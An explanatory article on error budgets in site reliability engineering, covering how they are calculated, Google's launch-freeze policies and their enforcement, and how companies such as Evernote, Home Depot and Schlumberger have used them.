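# Error budgets in site reliability engineering as leverage for specialist teams

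## What an error budget is and how it is calculated

An error budget is the amount of failure that a company agrees in advance to tolerate in an online service over a set period, such as four weeks or a quarter. The idea comes from site reliability engineering (SRE), Google's way of running services such as Search and Gmail with software engineers, also called SREs, who specialise in keeping them working. Developers may release new features only while some of the budget remains, which gives the reliability specialists some power over them. Safety staff at companies that develop AI are in a similar position, and such an arrangement might help them too.

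Ben Treynor Sloss, a career software engineer, built the first SRE team after he joined Google in 2003 and was put in charge of a "production team" of seven people. Companies had traditionally divided the work of running software between developers, who wrote it, and system administrators, who kept it running, often by hand. In *Introduction*, the first chapter of Google's 2016 book on SRE, Treynor Sloss describes SRE as the operations team that a software engineer would design. Its members write programs to do what administrators did manually, and Google caps their routine operational work at half of their time.

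### Why the two sides disagree

Developers want to launch features and win users, while site reliability engineers (SREs), who answer the pager at night, want the service to stay up. Roughly 70% of outages at Google result from changes to a running system, so the launches that earn developers credit are also a leading cause of trouble for SREs. Google's staff evaluations sharpen the conflict. According to *Embracing Risk*, another chapter of the book, the company evaluates product developers largely on how fast they ship and SREs on how reliable the service is. Each side also lacks some of the other's knowledge, since developers know how much effort and testing went into a release and SREs know how the service behaves once real users depend on it.

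Treynor Sloss calls the usual result trench warfare. Operations teams set up launch reviews, sometimes with a check for every problem that has ever caused an outage. Developers then make fewer "launches" and more "flag flips" and "incremental updates", which escape the review. Many teams reach an informal truce on how long to test a release, or how many users should get it first. Google objects that nobody can show that such a truce is the right one, since it may only reflect which engineers negotiate better. An error budget replaces the negotiation with a number, or at least moves the negotiation to a time when no particular launch is at stake.

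### Why the target is below 100%

Error budgets depend on accepting that a service will sometimes fail. Google begins its case for this by pointing out that someone whose phone works 99% of the time cannot tell a service that is 99.99% reliable from one that is 99.999% reliable, because the phone and the network fail far more often than either. Google has measured the typical background error rate of internet providers at between 0.01% and 1%. If a service fails less often than that, users cannot tell its failures from their provider's.

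Cost is another reason not to aim for perfect reliability. By Google's estimate, one step up in reliability may cost 100 times as much as the step before it. Part of that cost is spare machines, and the rest is the opportunity cost of having engineers harden a system instead of building things customers will see. Because change is the main source of outages, a team that achieved perfect reliability could keep it only by never updating its service again. Google's *Implementing SLOs*, from a 2018 companion workbook, concludes that the service would then stagnate and customers would leave anyway.

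These arguments are persuasive for failures that a user can undo by reloading a page. Treynor Sloss excepts pacemakers and anti-lock brakes from them.

### The formula

Three quantities build on one another. A service level indicator (SLI) is a measured share of good events:

SLI = good events ÷ all events

For a website, the good events might be successful requests, or pages that load in under 100 milliseconds. A service level objective (SLO) is the agreed target for that indicator over a set period, such as 99.9% of requests over four weeks. (A service level agreement, or SLA, is something else: a contract with customers that attaches consequences, such as a rebate, to missing a target.) The error budget is whatever the SLO leaves over:

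error budget = 1 − SLO

*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) calculates the budget for an imaginary game service. Its SLO is 99.9%, so its budget is 0.1%. If it receives 1,000,000 requests in four weeks, it may fail 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 of them. If traffic doubled, the service could fail 2,000 requests and still meet its target, because the budget is a share of the traffic. Google Cloud's current customer documentation, *Concepts in service monitoring*, gives the same formula. Beyer, Jones and colleagues have since rewritten the 2016 book as *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* (2026).

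Engineers often express the budget as time. A 0.1% budget is 43.2 minutes over 30 days (43,200 minutes), or about 40 minutes over four weeks. They also count targets in "nines", so 99.9% is three nines, and each additional nine cuts the permitted failure to a tenth. Google's *Availability Table* gives the equivalents in time; the second column here follows from the formula.

| SLO | Failures allowed per 1,000,000 requests | Downtime allowed in 30 days | Downtime allowed in a year |
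|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10,000 | 7.2 hours | 3.65 days |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 43.2 minutes | 8.76 hours |
| 99.99% | 100 | 4.32 minutes | 52.6 minutes |
| 99.999% | 10 | 25.9 seconds | 5.26 minutes |

Expressing the budget in minutes can mislead, because it assumes that the whole service is down and that traffic is steady. Google runs its services from many places at once, and some part of each is nearly always up, so it prefers to count failed requests. A fault that causes one request in ten to fail takes 432 minutes, more than seven hours, to use as much of the budget as a full outage uses in 43 minutes.

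### How an incident spends the budget

To calculate how much of the budget an incident uses, engineers divide the share of requests that failed by the share that may fail. In Google's example, a service has a quarterly SLO of 99.999%, and hence a budget of 0.001%. A problem that causes 0.0002% of the quarter's expected queries to fail uses 20% of that budget (0.0002 ÷ 0.001 = 0.2). The same problem would use only 0.2% of the budget in a service with a 99.9% target, so how serious an incident looks depends heavily on the target chosen beforehand.

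In the basic calculation, failures count against the budget whatever their cause, including network outages, data centre failures, faulty releases and persistent low-level errors that nobody has fixed. In Google's interview *In Conversation*, Treynor Sloss points out that a service with a 99.99% target that fails 0.01% of the time by itself has used up its whole budget with no benefit in return. Developers who want room for risky launches therefore have their own reason to fix such errors.

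Measuring every kind of failure in the same unit also lets a team compare them. The workbook describes a service with a budget of 109,897 errors over four weeks. A bad release causes 14,066 errors before engineers reverse it, or 13% of the budget. A database server fails and takes 20 hours to restore, causing 72,000 errors, or 65%. The company has had only one such server failure in five years, but it has two or three bad releases every year. Bad releases therefore cause about twice as many errors on average and deserve the engineers' attention first.

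### Fixed and rolling periods

An error budget needs a period, and the length of that period affects how long a single outage can last before it exceeds the budget. Google Cloud's *Designing SLOs* gives the example of a 99% target, which permits about 14 minutes of continuous downtime when measured over one day and about seven hours when measured over 30 days.

The period can follow the calendar or roll forward. With a calendar period, the budget resets to its full amount on the first day of each month or quarter. This fits the way companies plan and bill, but users will still remember a long outage from the day before the reset. Calendar periods also involve some guesswork, since nobody knows in the middle of a quarter how many requests will arrive in the rest of it.

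A rolling period always covers the same length of time up to the present, such as the last 28 days. Suppose the game service, with its budget of 1,000 failures, fails 900 requests in one afternoon. It has only 100 failures left until that afternoon drops out of the 28-day window, when it regains all 900 at once if traffic stays level. The 2016 book describes quarterly budgets. The workbook recommends a rolling four weeks for general use, partly because a whole number of weeks always contains the same number of weekends, when traffic may differ.

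### Burn rate

Google uses the burn rate, which is how fast a service is using up its error budget, to decide whether an engineer needs to respond to a problem immediately. The amount of budget left is of limited use for that decision. At a burn rate of 1, the budget runs out exactly at the end of the period. At a rate of 2, a 30-day budget lasts 15 days, and at a rate of 10 it lasts three. If a service with a 99.9% target fails completely, its burn rate is 1,000, and a 30-day budget runs out in 43 minutes.

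Google's *Alerting on SLOs* suggests paging an engineer when a service spends 2% of a 30-day budget within one hour. Thirty days contain 720 hours, so the corresponding burn rate is:

0.02 × 720 hours ÷ 1 hour = 14.4

For a 99.9% target, a burn rate of 14.4 means that 1.44% of requests are failing, when the sustainable rate is 0.1%. If nobody fixed the fault, it would use up the budget in 50 hours. Google also suggests paging an engineer when a service uses 5% of its budget in six hours (a burn rate of 6), and opening a ticket that can wait until the next working day when it uses 10% in three days (a burn rate of 1).

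This calculation requires a lot of traffic to be useful. Google gives the example of a service that gets 10 requests an hour, or 7,200 in 30 days. At a 99.9% target, its budget allows seven failed requests. A single failure raises that hour's error rate to 10%, which is a burn rate of 100, and uses 13.9% of the monthly budget, though the cause may be a brief glitch that isn't worth investigating. Very strict targets leave too little time for anyone to respond to a complete outage. At 99.999%, such an outage uses up the month's budget in 26 seconds, which is shorter than the interval at which many monitoring systems collect data. The only protection is a design that makes a complete outage very unlikely, for example by releasing each change to 1% of users first.

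### Who chooses the target and who measures it

Treynor Sloss argues that the right level of reliability is a product question, not a technical one, and depends on what users will be happy with, what they pay and what alternatives they have. When Google bought YouTube in 2006, it gave the site a lower reliability target than its business products because YouTube was still changing quickly and new features mattered more.

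Where failures lead to lost revenue, as in advertising, a team can calculate whether a higher target is worthwhile. Google gives the example of a service that earns $1 million and could raise its target from 99.9% to 99.99%. The service would then successfully handle another 0.09% of requests, and if all requests are worth the same, this would bring in $1,000,000 × 0.0009 = $900. The improvement is worthwhile only if it costs less than $900. This calculation probably understates the value of reliability because it leaves out customer frustration and bad press, which Google concedes are hard to measure.

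Google discourages teams from far exceeding the target as well as from missing it. A team that far exceeds it passes up chances to release features, and users come to depend on the better performance. Google's *Service Level Objectives* describes an internal service called Chubby that was so reliable its operators began to schedule outages.

In the procedure Google describes, product management sets the SLO, with advice from SREs on what is feasible, and a monitoring system measures the service's performance. The workbook calls for wider agreement. Product managers must accept that performance below the target is bad enough to spend engineering time on, developers must agree to reduce the risk to users once the budget is gone, and the people who run the service must believe they can meet the target without exhausting themselves. In a large organisation, the product manager normally owns the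 SLO afterwards.

Google calls its monitoring system a neutral third party, and the counting is neutral, but people decide what the system counts and where. If it counts requests from the server's log, it misses every request that never reached the server, so the budget can look healthy while users see errors. Google's remedy is to check the figures against other evidence of unhappy users. The workbook plots one service's daily support tickets against its daily budget loss. The two tend to rise together, but on one day users filed 40 tickets and the service lost no budget.

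## Google's launch freeze and the authority behind it

When a service has used up its error budget, Google stops releasing new features for it until its performance recovers. This launch freeze replaced launch reviews, which developers had learned to evade with "flag flips" and small updates. According to Google's SRE book, they also split products up so that fewer features came up for review. Relabeling a change does not get around an error budget, because a flag flip that breaks the service uses up the budget just as a launch would.

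### The argument from advance agreement

In his interview with Google, Treynor Sloss explains that the product side chooses the reliability target before any particular launch is in dispute, so SREs have no opinion of their own to defend when the service falls below it. He calls the situation a "physics problem" because the developers have already said how much reliability users need, the service is measurably below that level, and everyone has to wait until it recovers.

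SREs "measure and enforce", in his phrase, but they don't assess the developers' work. While budget remains, developers may launch whatever they want, with as much or as little testing as they choose. If the service still meets its target, the developers are evidently judging their risks well, and SREs have no reason to interfere.

Once the error budget runs out, SREs stop all launches except urgent fixes that improve availability. They can't tell which launches are safe, and Treynor Sloss thinks it would be fruitless for them to guess. The rule is crude, because it holds back a well-tested feature along with a careless one. But SREs can apply it without knowing anything about the code, and developers gain nothing by hiding information from them.

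Treynor Sloss says he did not anticipate that the freeze would also lead developers to press one another for more testing. Several small teams often work on one Google service and share its budget. A developer with a launch due next week may lose it if another team's poorly tested feature uses up the budget this week, so the developer has a reason to ask the manager above both teams for more testing. Developers can argue this better than SREs can because they know much more about one another's work. They also have a reason to release a feature to 1% of users first, since a failure then uses little of the budget.

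This self-policing should work best where several teams share a budget and can see what the others are doing. If a team has a service to itself, its mistakes hold up only its own launches. The argument also relies on past performance as evidence of good judgement, but a careless team can stay within its budget for months if its worst mistakes are rare, and SREs who have stopped assessing code won't object until after the failure.

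### The example policy, clause by clause

Thurgood turns the argument into written rules for the imaginary game service, which releases new server code daily and new app versions weekly. When the data show that reliability matters more than new features, the policy is meant to give teams permission to focus on reliability, not to punish them.

Releases go ahead as usual if the service met its SLO over the preceding four weeks. If it exceeded its error budget for that period, the team halts all changes and releases until the service is back within the SLO. The rule covers changes to data as well as to code, which makes it harder for developers to avoid the freeze by calling a launch something else.

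The team may still release security fixes and fixes for "P0" problems, Google's highest priority, for which everyone drops other work. The second exemption could tempt a developer to label an ordinary fix P0. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* has narrower exemptions, covering only urgent security fixes and fixes for bugs that contributed to the errors. It also lets developers launch only "within reason" while budget remains, a qualification missing from Treynor Sloss's account.

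A separate clause governs what the engineers work on after a missed target, and this depends on the cause.

| The team must work on reliability if: | The team may go on building features if: |
|---|---|
| its own bug or procedural error used up the budget | a company-wide network problem caused the outage |
| a postmortem (a written analysis of the incident) finds a way to make the service less dependent on another system | another team's service caused the outage, and that team has frozen its own releases |
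| the monitoring system missed errors that would have put the service over budget | load tests or other traffic outside the SLO used up the budget |
| | the monitoring system counted errors that affected no users |

Even in the cases on the right, the clause excuses the team only from reliability work and not from the freeze, so developers may build features that they can't release because somebody else's network failed. In the SRE book, Google defends charging such failures to the budget by arguing that everyone shares responsibility for keeping the service up. Hilton, Warner and Bramley (2018), in *Good housekeeping for error budgets*, concede that this "seems harsh" on the developers, although users don't care why a service broke. They suggest using the record of failures to press the owners of the faulty platform for improvements, or redesigning the service so that it can switch to another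 region.

The two cases of miscounted errors still require some judgement. Somebody has to decide whether an error affected users, and a team facing weeks of reliability work has an interest in the answer.

Thurgood also requires a team to write a postmortem if a single incident uses more than 20% of the four-week budget, and to give top priority to at least one task that addresses the root cause. The game service has a budget of 1,000 failed requests, so the rule applies to any incident that causes more than 200. A team could have four such incidents before it faced a freeze. If a single class of outage uses more than 20% of a quarter's budget, the team's plan for the next quarter must include a top-priority item to address it. Quarterly plans are public at Google, and teams have to answer for them.

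The policy reduces the number of things people can argue about. If they still disagree about the calculation or what the policy requires, the chief technology officer decides. Thurgood gives no criteria for that decision.

### One service over 60 days

Google has published another policy, with a series of escalating responses. Alex Bramley, a Google SRE, told the podcast Conversations about Software Engineering that he adapted it from the one used by his former team at Google Play, the company's app store. *Applying the Escalation Policy* (Tipton and Bramley, 2018) tests it on several hypothetical incidents. The service in these examples has a 99.9% target and normally fails 0.05% of requests, so routine errors use half of its error budget.

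In the longest of their scenarios, a faulty change raises the failure rate to 0.15%, one and a half times what the target allows. Few users would notice, and nobody can find the cause.

| Day | Budget | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Within budget | The faulty change reaches users. |
| 5 | 7-day budget gone | An automatic ticket alerts the SRE on call. |
| 7 | | SREs ask the developers for help. Together they guess that slow code is to blame. |
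| 16 | | The developers' fix goes out in a normal release and fails to solve the problem. |
| 20 | 30-day budget gone | SREs stop releases. Two developers and one SRE make the fault their priority. |
| 60 | 90-day budget gone | SREs ask senior executives for many more engineers. The developers find flaws in the design and rewrite some features, and the error rate returns to normal. |

The dates come from dividing the allowance, 0.1% a day for 30 days, by the error rate of 0.15% a day, which gives 20 days. This leaves out the routine errors from before the fault. A rolling 30-day period would include them, so the service would reach its limit on day 15 of the fault, after 15 days at 0.05% and 15 at 0.15%.

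The freeze comes too late for the simplest remedy, going back to the previous version. The service releases new code every day, and by day 16 it is no longer practical to reverse two weeks of it. If SREs had stopped releases on day 7, when they first asked for help, they might still have had that option.

Once the freeze begins, the service still has to be repaired. The working party makes it more efficient, sending out fixes in a weekly patch, but the error rate stays high for another 40 days. The freeze gives the developers a reason to lend engineers. In Bramley's account, an SRE manager tells the developers' manager that none of their features will reach users until the service recovers, and asks for a couple of engineers to work on the fault. Those engineers can unblock everyone else, and there is little point in building more features in the meantime. Bramley's interview describes this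 as the usual outcome at Google. In the 60-day scenario, a couple of engineers are not enough, and SREs have to go to the executives.

Developers also resist most during slow failures like this one. After a four-hour total outage, anyone who insisted their feature should take priority would get "laughed out of the room", Bramley says. When the error rate is only slightly too high, developers can plausibly ask for an exception, and this is when SREs most often need an executive to enforce the policy.

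### Overspending without a freeze

A service can exhaust its budget under this policy and still release features. Tipton and Bramley describe an outage in which half of all requests fail for an hour because of another team's faulty release. The outage uses about 70% of the 30-day budget, and routine errors take the total over the limit. If SREs judge that such a fault is rare enough, or that the engineers have done enough to prevent another, they need not stop releases. The policy deliberately favours fast development. SREs would take stronger action if the same thing happened two weeks running. If nobody could explain the outage after a week of investigation, they would pause feature releases, normally until the outage was more than 30 days old.

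Thurgood's policy would instead require the team to halt releases for four weeks after the explained outage, until the bad hour dropped out of the period, unless the budget had more room to begin with. Tipton and Bramley's leniency is sensible in this case, since a month without launches would not help with a fault that another team has already corrected. But it requires SREs to decide which causes are rare and which fixes are adequate. Treynor Sloss wanted to spare them such decisions, which also give developers something to argue about again.

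Hilton and colleagues regard a freeze as a last resort and suggest trying other measures first. A team that normally spends 95% of its time on features and 5% on reliability could agree to split its time equally while the service is below target. A company could pay for extra capacity if that would prevent the failures. It could also appoint someone to study the failures and recommend changes, provided it has committed beforehand to prioritizing those changes.

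They are cautious partly because freezes can cause outages later. If developers keep building features they can't release, the changes accumulate, and some will almost inevitably break something when they all go out. For example, Google tends to have unusually many failures in the week after its freezes around Black Friday and New Year. Thurgood's policy carries the same risk when it allows teams to continue feature work during a freeze.

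The length of a freeze is another difficulty. With a rolling period, launches can't resume until enough old failures drop out of the period, and Hilton and colleagues would extend the freeze until 20% of the budget is free again. One very bad day could therefore stop launches for a month, which they admit "may not be acceptable" in practice. If it isn't, they would at least want the team to release much less often.

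Hilton and colleagues also describe an override, which they call a silver bullet. It gives product managers a very limited right to release a critical feature during a freeze, such as one the company has promised to show at a conference. To keep these releases rare, the company treats each one as a failure and requires a postmortem explaining why it was needed. They present this as something a company could adopt, and do not report how often Google's own product managers have used it.

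The silver bullet lets product managers override the freeze that is supposed to restrain them. This makes some sense, because those who want an exception badly enough will look for one anyway, and a formal procedure leaves a record of it. But a postmortem is little deterrent when the whole company is waiting for a launch, so the limit on the number of silver bullets probably matters more.

### Executive backing and changes to the target

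The SRE book acknowledges in brackets that self-policing works only if SREs have the authority to stop launches when a service misses its target. It adds in the first chapter that a product team might not accept a halt for the rest of the quarter unless its own management required it.

At Google, that authority came from senior executives. Treynor Sloss recalls in the Google interview that a few disputes reached the vice president for technical infrastructure and eventually the chief executive. "They always back the SRE team," he says, "so people don't even bother trying anymore." He warns that other companies may not give their SREs the same support.

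Bramley thinks writing a policy is probably not worth the trouble without an executive sponsor. When a policy is new, people tend to accept it in general and then ask whether it really applies to them. The sponsor has to keep answering that it does until they stop asking. To win this support, Bramley advises SREs to show executives what past outages have cost, since product managers already have figures for what their features will earn. Google's *SRE Team Lifecycles* recommends error budgets even to companies that have no SREs, but only if their leaders commit to following the policy.

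Advance agreement makes the executive's job easier, because the executive only has to confirm what both sides have already accepted. Otherwise, an SRE would have to persuade the executive that a particular launch is too dangerous, often against developers who know more about it. After a few such confirmations, an appeal looks like a waste of time, and SREs can stop launches without asking anyone. Their power still depends on what people expect the executive to do, and a few rulings in favour of product teams could presumably undo it.

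Google also allows a product team that is having trouble launching features to loosen its SLO, which increases its error budget and can end a freeze. Suppose the game service has failed 1,400 of its 1,000,000 requests. It is 400 over its budget at 99.9%, but loosening the SLO to 99.8% would raise the budget to 2,000, leaving 600, and releases could resume at once.

This is hard to reconcile with the argument from advance agreement. Treynor Sloss tells developers in a freeze, "You can't change your mind now," but he doesn't explain when they can. The earlier agreement means little if a team can loosen its target during a freeze, though the current freeze keeps its force if the team has to wait until the next quarter.

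Some targets are worth loosening because a team has set them higher than its users need. Bramley recommends reviewing SLOs at least once a year and comparing them with support calls and complaints. If a service misses its target badly and no users complain, the target may be too strict. Reviewing on a fixed date also keeps that question separate from the pressure for a particular launch.

### Scarce SREs and the threat to hand a service back

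SREs also have leverage apart from the freeze, because developers want their help and may not get it. In the early years, Google couldn't hire SREs as fast as its product teams asked for them. Treynor Sloss took advantage of the shortage by sending SREs where they would do the most good and declining projects that offered only routine operational work. By his estimate, one SRE replaces two software engineers doing the same work, which kept demand high.

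Google has kept SREs scarce. Its *SRE Engagement Model* puts their number at less than 10% of the number of developers. *How Google SRE and Developers Work Together* (Petoff and Leng, 2021) reported that the company had more than 3,000 SREs, in a central organisation separate from the product groups, and that many services had no SRE support. SREs conduct a "production readiness review" before they agree to run a service, so developers who want their help have to build something reasonably easy to operate.

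They also have to keep it that way, because SREs are free to leave. Any SRE may transfer to another SRE team, and those who are software engineers may return to ordinary development, though most don't. For this to work, Google has to treat the two groups as equals, with the same performance standards and comparable pay. It also checks that SREs are promoted at the same rate as other engineers.

Treynor Sloss says that he uses this freedom as a threat "all the time". If developers build a system that is miserable to run, its SREs will leave, and he will let them. When too few remain, his organisation hands the service back, and the developers have to answer the pager themselves. SREs can also return part of the work when operational tasks exceed Google's cap, passing bugs, tickets and on-call shifts to the developers until the load falls. Google Cloud describes SREs offering developers a choice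 when a service starts to page the SREs more often. The options include giving up SRE support for that service or for some of the developers' other services.

The way Google pays for SREs adds to the pressure on developers. In a later interview on Google's podcast, Treynor Sloss explains that each additional SRE on a product means one fewer developer, so both sides want a service that needs few SREs. But product groups also fund the specialists who can stop their launches. Petoff and Leng explain that the SRE organisation controls a post once it receives it, which gives SREs some protection. Even so, either side may end the partnership, and SREs must return a service if its developers want it back.

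Google has published two accounts of partnerships that ended, and neither fits the threat very well. In one, SREs supported the developers of a tool that protects Google's products from abuse. The developers had to release new defences quickly whenever an attack began, but the SREs kept asking for more analysis of how each change might affect the wider system. The SREs had become reviewers, much like the operations teams that error budgets were meant to replace. Managers set up a new infrastructure team among the developers, and the SREs trained it and then withdrew from direct support. Google reports that the developers worked faster afterwards and that reliability did not suffer.

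In the other partnership, two SRE teams had spent a decade supporting a data analysis pipeline that Google's revenue depended on. When the pipeline began to reach its limits, the developers started on a replacement and put less effort into the old system, though its use was still growing rapidly. Communication between the developers and the SREs broke down, and managers eventually gave the developers control of both systems and disbanded the SRE teams. The developers then had more operational work and a difficult learning period, but they could often find faults faster because they knew the code. Google says that in a healthier relationship, the SREs would have handed the pipeline back to the developers for a short time and resumed support once it was stable.

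In both cases the developers gained control over their service. The threat to hand back operations gives developers a reason to build systems that are easy to run, and it protects SREs from having to keep running bad ones. It is less useful for stopping a dangerous launch, because carrying it out removes the independent specialists from the service that most needs them.

### Whether freezes are rare because they work

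Treynor Sloss says that Google has to freeze launches "very rarely", while Bramley describes pausing features as "something that Google does a lot", and neither gives a figure. Some of the difference may arise because Treynor Sloss speaks as the head of SRE across the company, while Bramley draws on his experience at Google Play, where the policy paused features mainly for slow failures that a week of work had not fixed.

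If Treynor Sloss is right, freezes could be rare because the threat of one works. Developers who take the threat seriously will test more carefully as their error budget runs low, so SREs will seldom have to impose a freeze. But freezes would also be rare if Google had largely stopped using them. SREs might accept that a fault is unlikely to recur, product managers might loosen the target, or a team might agree to spend more time on reliability and carry on launching.

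Very rare freezes are a little surprising, because Google encourages teams to spend most of their error budget on launches, and teams that did so would sometimes exceed it through bad luck alone. If teams almost never exceed their budgets, most must be staying well within them, perhaps because they fear a freeze or because their targets are easy to meet.

Counting freezes isn't enough to tell these explanations apart. It would help to know how many services exhausted their budgets, how many of those stopped launching, and how often a team loosened its SLO or used a silver bullet instead. If few services overspent and nearly all of those stopped launching, deterrence would be the more likely explanation, provided the targets were demanding. If many overspent and few stopped, the rule would be mostly for show.

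Without such figures, the best evidence is what SREs remember. Alex Hidalgo, a former Google SRE who later wrote a book about SLOs, said on Google's *The One With SLOs* that the company's books were wrong to concentrate on a choice between shipping features and working on reliability. He called this a very narrow view of error budgets, but one that "worked very well for most teams at Google". Together with Bramley's account of managers lending engineers to end a freeze, this suggests the rule had real force inside the company. However, Hidalgo, Bramley and Treynor Sloss all speak from the SRE side, and a developer whose launch was held up might remember it differently.

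## How the freeze has worked at other companies

Many companies outside Google have adopted SLOs, but there is little public evidence that they stop launches when a service uses up its error budget. Surveys mostly count how many companies have SLOs. The best-known case studies describe companies that used their error budgets to decide where to put engineers.

### What the surveys measure

The most direct evidence on what companies do after missing a target comes from a survey by Google and the publisher O'Reilly, reported in *SLO Adoption and Usage in Site Reliability Engineering* (McCoy and Forsgren, 2020). Of the 572 respondents, all with a professional interest in software development and operations, a third worked in the technology industry, about three-quarters were in North America or Europe, and only 7% were SREs. Because the survey went to people interested in the subject, it probably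 overstates how common SLOs were.

Of the respondents, 46% used SLOs. Of those, 90% acted when a service missed its target, or at most about two in five of everyone surveyed. Respondents could give several answers. The most common, at 73%, was non-disciplinary internal action, and 55% chose only that. Some 31% gave service credits to all users, including those the outage had not affected.

A launch freeze would count as internal action, but McCoy and Forsgren did not separate it from other internal actions, such as a meeting or a bug report. They chose not to study how companies use error budgets because not all teams have them. They report that 12% of SLO users reviewed their targets after exceeding an error budget. Such a review might tighten, loosen or keep the target, and it need not delay a launch.

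Among SLO users, 12% set their strictest target at 100%, which leaves no error budget and makes a freeze hardly workable. Under Thurgood's policy, a single failed request would then stop releases for four weeks. About 40% of SLO users had used SLOs for a year or less, and McCoy and Forsgren thought many of them were probably only beginning to explore error budgets.

Later surveys by companies that sell monitoring or SLO software focus on adoption. In 2023, 82% of respondents to a survey by Nobl9, which sells SLO software, planned to use SLOs more, according to APMdigest. The newest survey is *The State of SRE and Platform Engineering* (2026) by Dynatrace, a monitoring company. Between October 2025 and January 2026, Dynatrace surveyed 919 managers and senior staff at companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million and found that 89% used SLOs on at least some teams.

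Dynatrace's chapter on SLOs gives no figure for what companies do after missing one. The closest thing to a freeze in the chapter is the "quality gate", an automated check that new code must pass before release. Many companies use these gates to check compliance with SLOs, and only 2% of respondents in Dynatrace's *AI is changing the reliability game for SREs* reported having no gates. A gate can hold back a release, but it usually tests the new code, whereas a freeze responds to failures that users have already experienced. Dynatrace also doesn't say how often a gate stopped a release or who could override one.

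A company can also have SLOs without using them much. *The SRE Report 2026* (2026), from Catchpoint, another monitoring company, surveyed 418 people in reliability jobs in July and August 2025. Only about 24% said their teams actively used SLOs or error budgets to detect or reduce slowdowns, while 67% chose dashboards or alerts. The gap between that 24% and Dynatrace's 89% exaggerates the difference, because Catchpoint's question covered only slowdowns and Dynatrace surveyed only large companies. Even so, some of the companies in the 89% may have targets that few of their engineers consult. Catchpoint's report doesn't cover what happens when a team misses a target, so the 2020 survey is still the best available guide to that, although it is more than six years old.

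### Evernote, Home Depot and Schlumberger

Case studies give more detail about consequences. Evernote makes a note-taking app, Home Depot is a large American chain of home improvement stores, and Schlumberger supplies technology to the oil and gas industry. All three adopted SLOs with help from a Google SRE team that advises cloud customers. Staff from Evernote and Home Depot wrote accounts for *SLO Engineering Case Studies*, a chapter of Google's 2018 workbook, and McCoy and Forsgren describe Schlumberger's experience and what happened later at Evernote. Google had little reason to publish failures, so these are probably among the more successful attempts.

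| Company | Who agreed the target | Response to a missed target | Was a launch stopped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evernote | Engineers, after talking to customer support and product teams | A monthly review, followed by fixes | No case reported |
| Home Depot | Mainly the developers of each service | A review, after which developers improved the service or changed the target | No; a freeze was a future plan |
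| Schlumberger | SREs with the product and business teams | A 30-day feature freeze | The rule existed, but no case reported |

Evernote's first target was 99.95% uptime in each calendar month, which allows about 22 minutes of downtime in 30 days. Its engineers used the result to decide what to fix next. The target also affected at least one launch. In 2017, while engineers were chasing a complex bug, product developers asked to spread the usual weekly release over five periods, each of which might disrupt users. The two groups calculated the effect on the SLO and agreed on two periods, so the release went ahead with less disruption than five would have caused.

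A more serious problem at Evernote was the Userstore, a database that nearly every feature depended on and that had a major outage about every six months. One outage used 600% of the 30-day error budget, or roughly 130 minutes of downtime at a 99.95% target. Thurgood's policy would have halted ordinary releases after such an outage. The engineer responsible for the database showed the budget figures to Evernote's leaders, who gave him the engineering time for a major redesign. The outages did not recur in the quarter after the new design went in.

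The engineer got what Google's SREs hope to get from a freeze: other people's time to repair the service. But the outage had to happen several times first, and he had to persuade the leaders because he had no agreed rule to point to. A freeze might not have directly prevented the outages, since they came at times of heavy traffic and McCoy and Forsgren do not trace them to new releases. Its main benefit would have been to free engineers sooner.

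In Blameless' *Garrett Plasky Shares How SLOs Transformed Evernote*, Plasky, who led an SRE team at Evernote, says that his vice president was as keen on error budgets as he was. Plasky spent a day each month preparing a presentation on the budget, and its audience grew from the SRE team to include engineering managers and the chief financial officer.

Home Depot spread SLOs much faster. It had moved to small teams that could release code whenever they wanted but shared responsibility for running it. In the company's account, William Bonnell describes workshops, stickers, T-shirts and a weekly report to senior leaders. The company also gave every development manager an annual goal of setting and measuring SLOs. Within a year the number of services with SLOs rose from about 50 to 800.

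That goal rewarded managers for having a target and measuring it, which is easier than meeting it. Developers who missed a target could conclude that it was unrealistic and change it. Bonnell wanted teams to stop releasing features when a service fell below its target, but he described this as the next step. He also wanted product managers to set the targets, though they found the scheme harder to understand than engineers did. The scheme may have spread quickly because Home Depot asked so little of its teams. Developers would probably have been slower to register 800 services if each registration had given somebody the right to stop their launches.

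Schlumberger had the strictest written rule of the three. In 2018 it went from shipping major versions of its software once a year to delivering it over the internet, and teams could then release features every two weeks. If a service used up its budget or came close, the team had to stop releasing features for 30 days and work on reliability. Each team's policy specified whether the freeze covered the whole service or only the faulty component.

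McCoy and Forsgren describe a severe reliability problem at Schlumberger that SREs again addressed through persuasion. For early users of a program for planning oil fields, only 20–30% of data uploads succeeded. Even a 90% target would have allowed at most a seventh of those failures. The developers had heard about the problem from customers, but SREs supplied the figures that convinced the business side to pay for a repair. The program was still in trials, which may explain why McCoy and Forsgren don't mention a freeze. After 18 months, SREs were still trying to get product managers to use error budgets in their decisions, because most had always believed they must never break the service.

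The company's strictest target was also fairly lenient. At 99.55%, it allowed more than three hours of downtime in 30 days, nine times as much as Evernote's target did. A company with such targets will seldom need to enforce its freeze.

GitLab, which makes software for developers, measures each development group against a target of 99.95%. GitLab's *Engineering Error Budgets* says the first version was meant to provide objective data and more insight into individual features. When a group falls below the target, a central team helps it find out why and improve the features responsible, according to GitLab's *How we share SLIs across engineering departments* (2022). This is closer to Evernote's practice than to a freeze.

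None of these companies describes stopping a launch because an error budget had run out. They may have stopped some without mentioning it, since case studies leave out a lot. But Google was trying to persuade other companies to adopt error budgets, and a freeze that worked at one of its customers would have been an excellent example.

### Reliability theater

Even a written freeze has little force if the SLO doesn't reflect what users experience. *Avoiding the 'SLOs as Reliability Theater' trap* (Scott, 2021) describes how this can happen. Jacob Scott, an engineer who worked on reliability at the payments company Stripe, was concerned that when executives introduce SLOs mainly to hold teams accountable, teams may look at them only before a presentation to management, to make sure the graphs look good. The company then has targets, measurements and regular reviews but doesn't use them to make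 decisions.

Scott also describes how accurate graphs can mislead. Web servers attach a status code to every response, and a company might measure its users' happiness by the share of responses with the code for success. If a fault makes the service return wrong data with that code, every wrong answer counts as a good event. The error budget stays full, and developers are still allowed to launch. Scott relates this to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less useful once people treat it as the goal.

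An error budget can miss a serious outage even if no one cheats. Evernote first measured its uptime with an outside program that tried to reach the service once a minute and needed at least 75 seconds to register a failure. During some of the Userstore outages, the service kept failing and recovering, so a major problem could use up almost none of the error budget. Engineers eventually switched to counting real users' requests. If Evernote had relied on an automatic freeze before then, some of its worst outages might not have triggered it.

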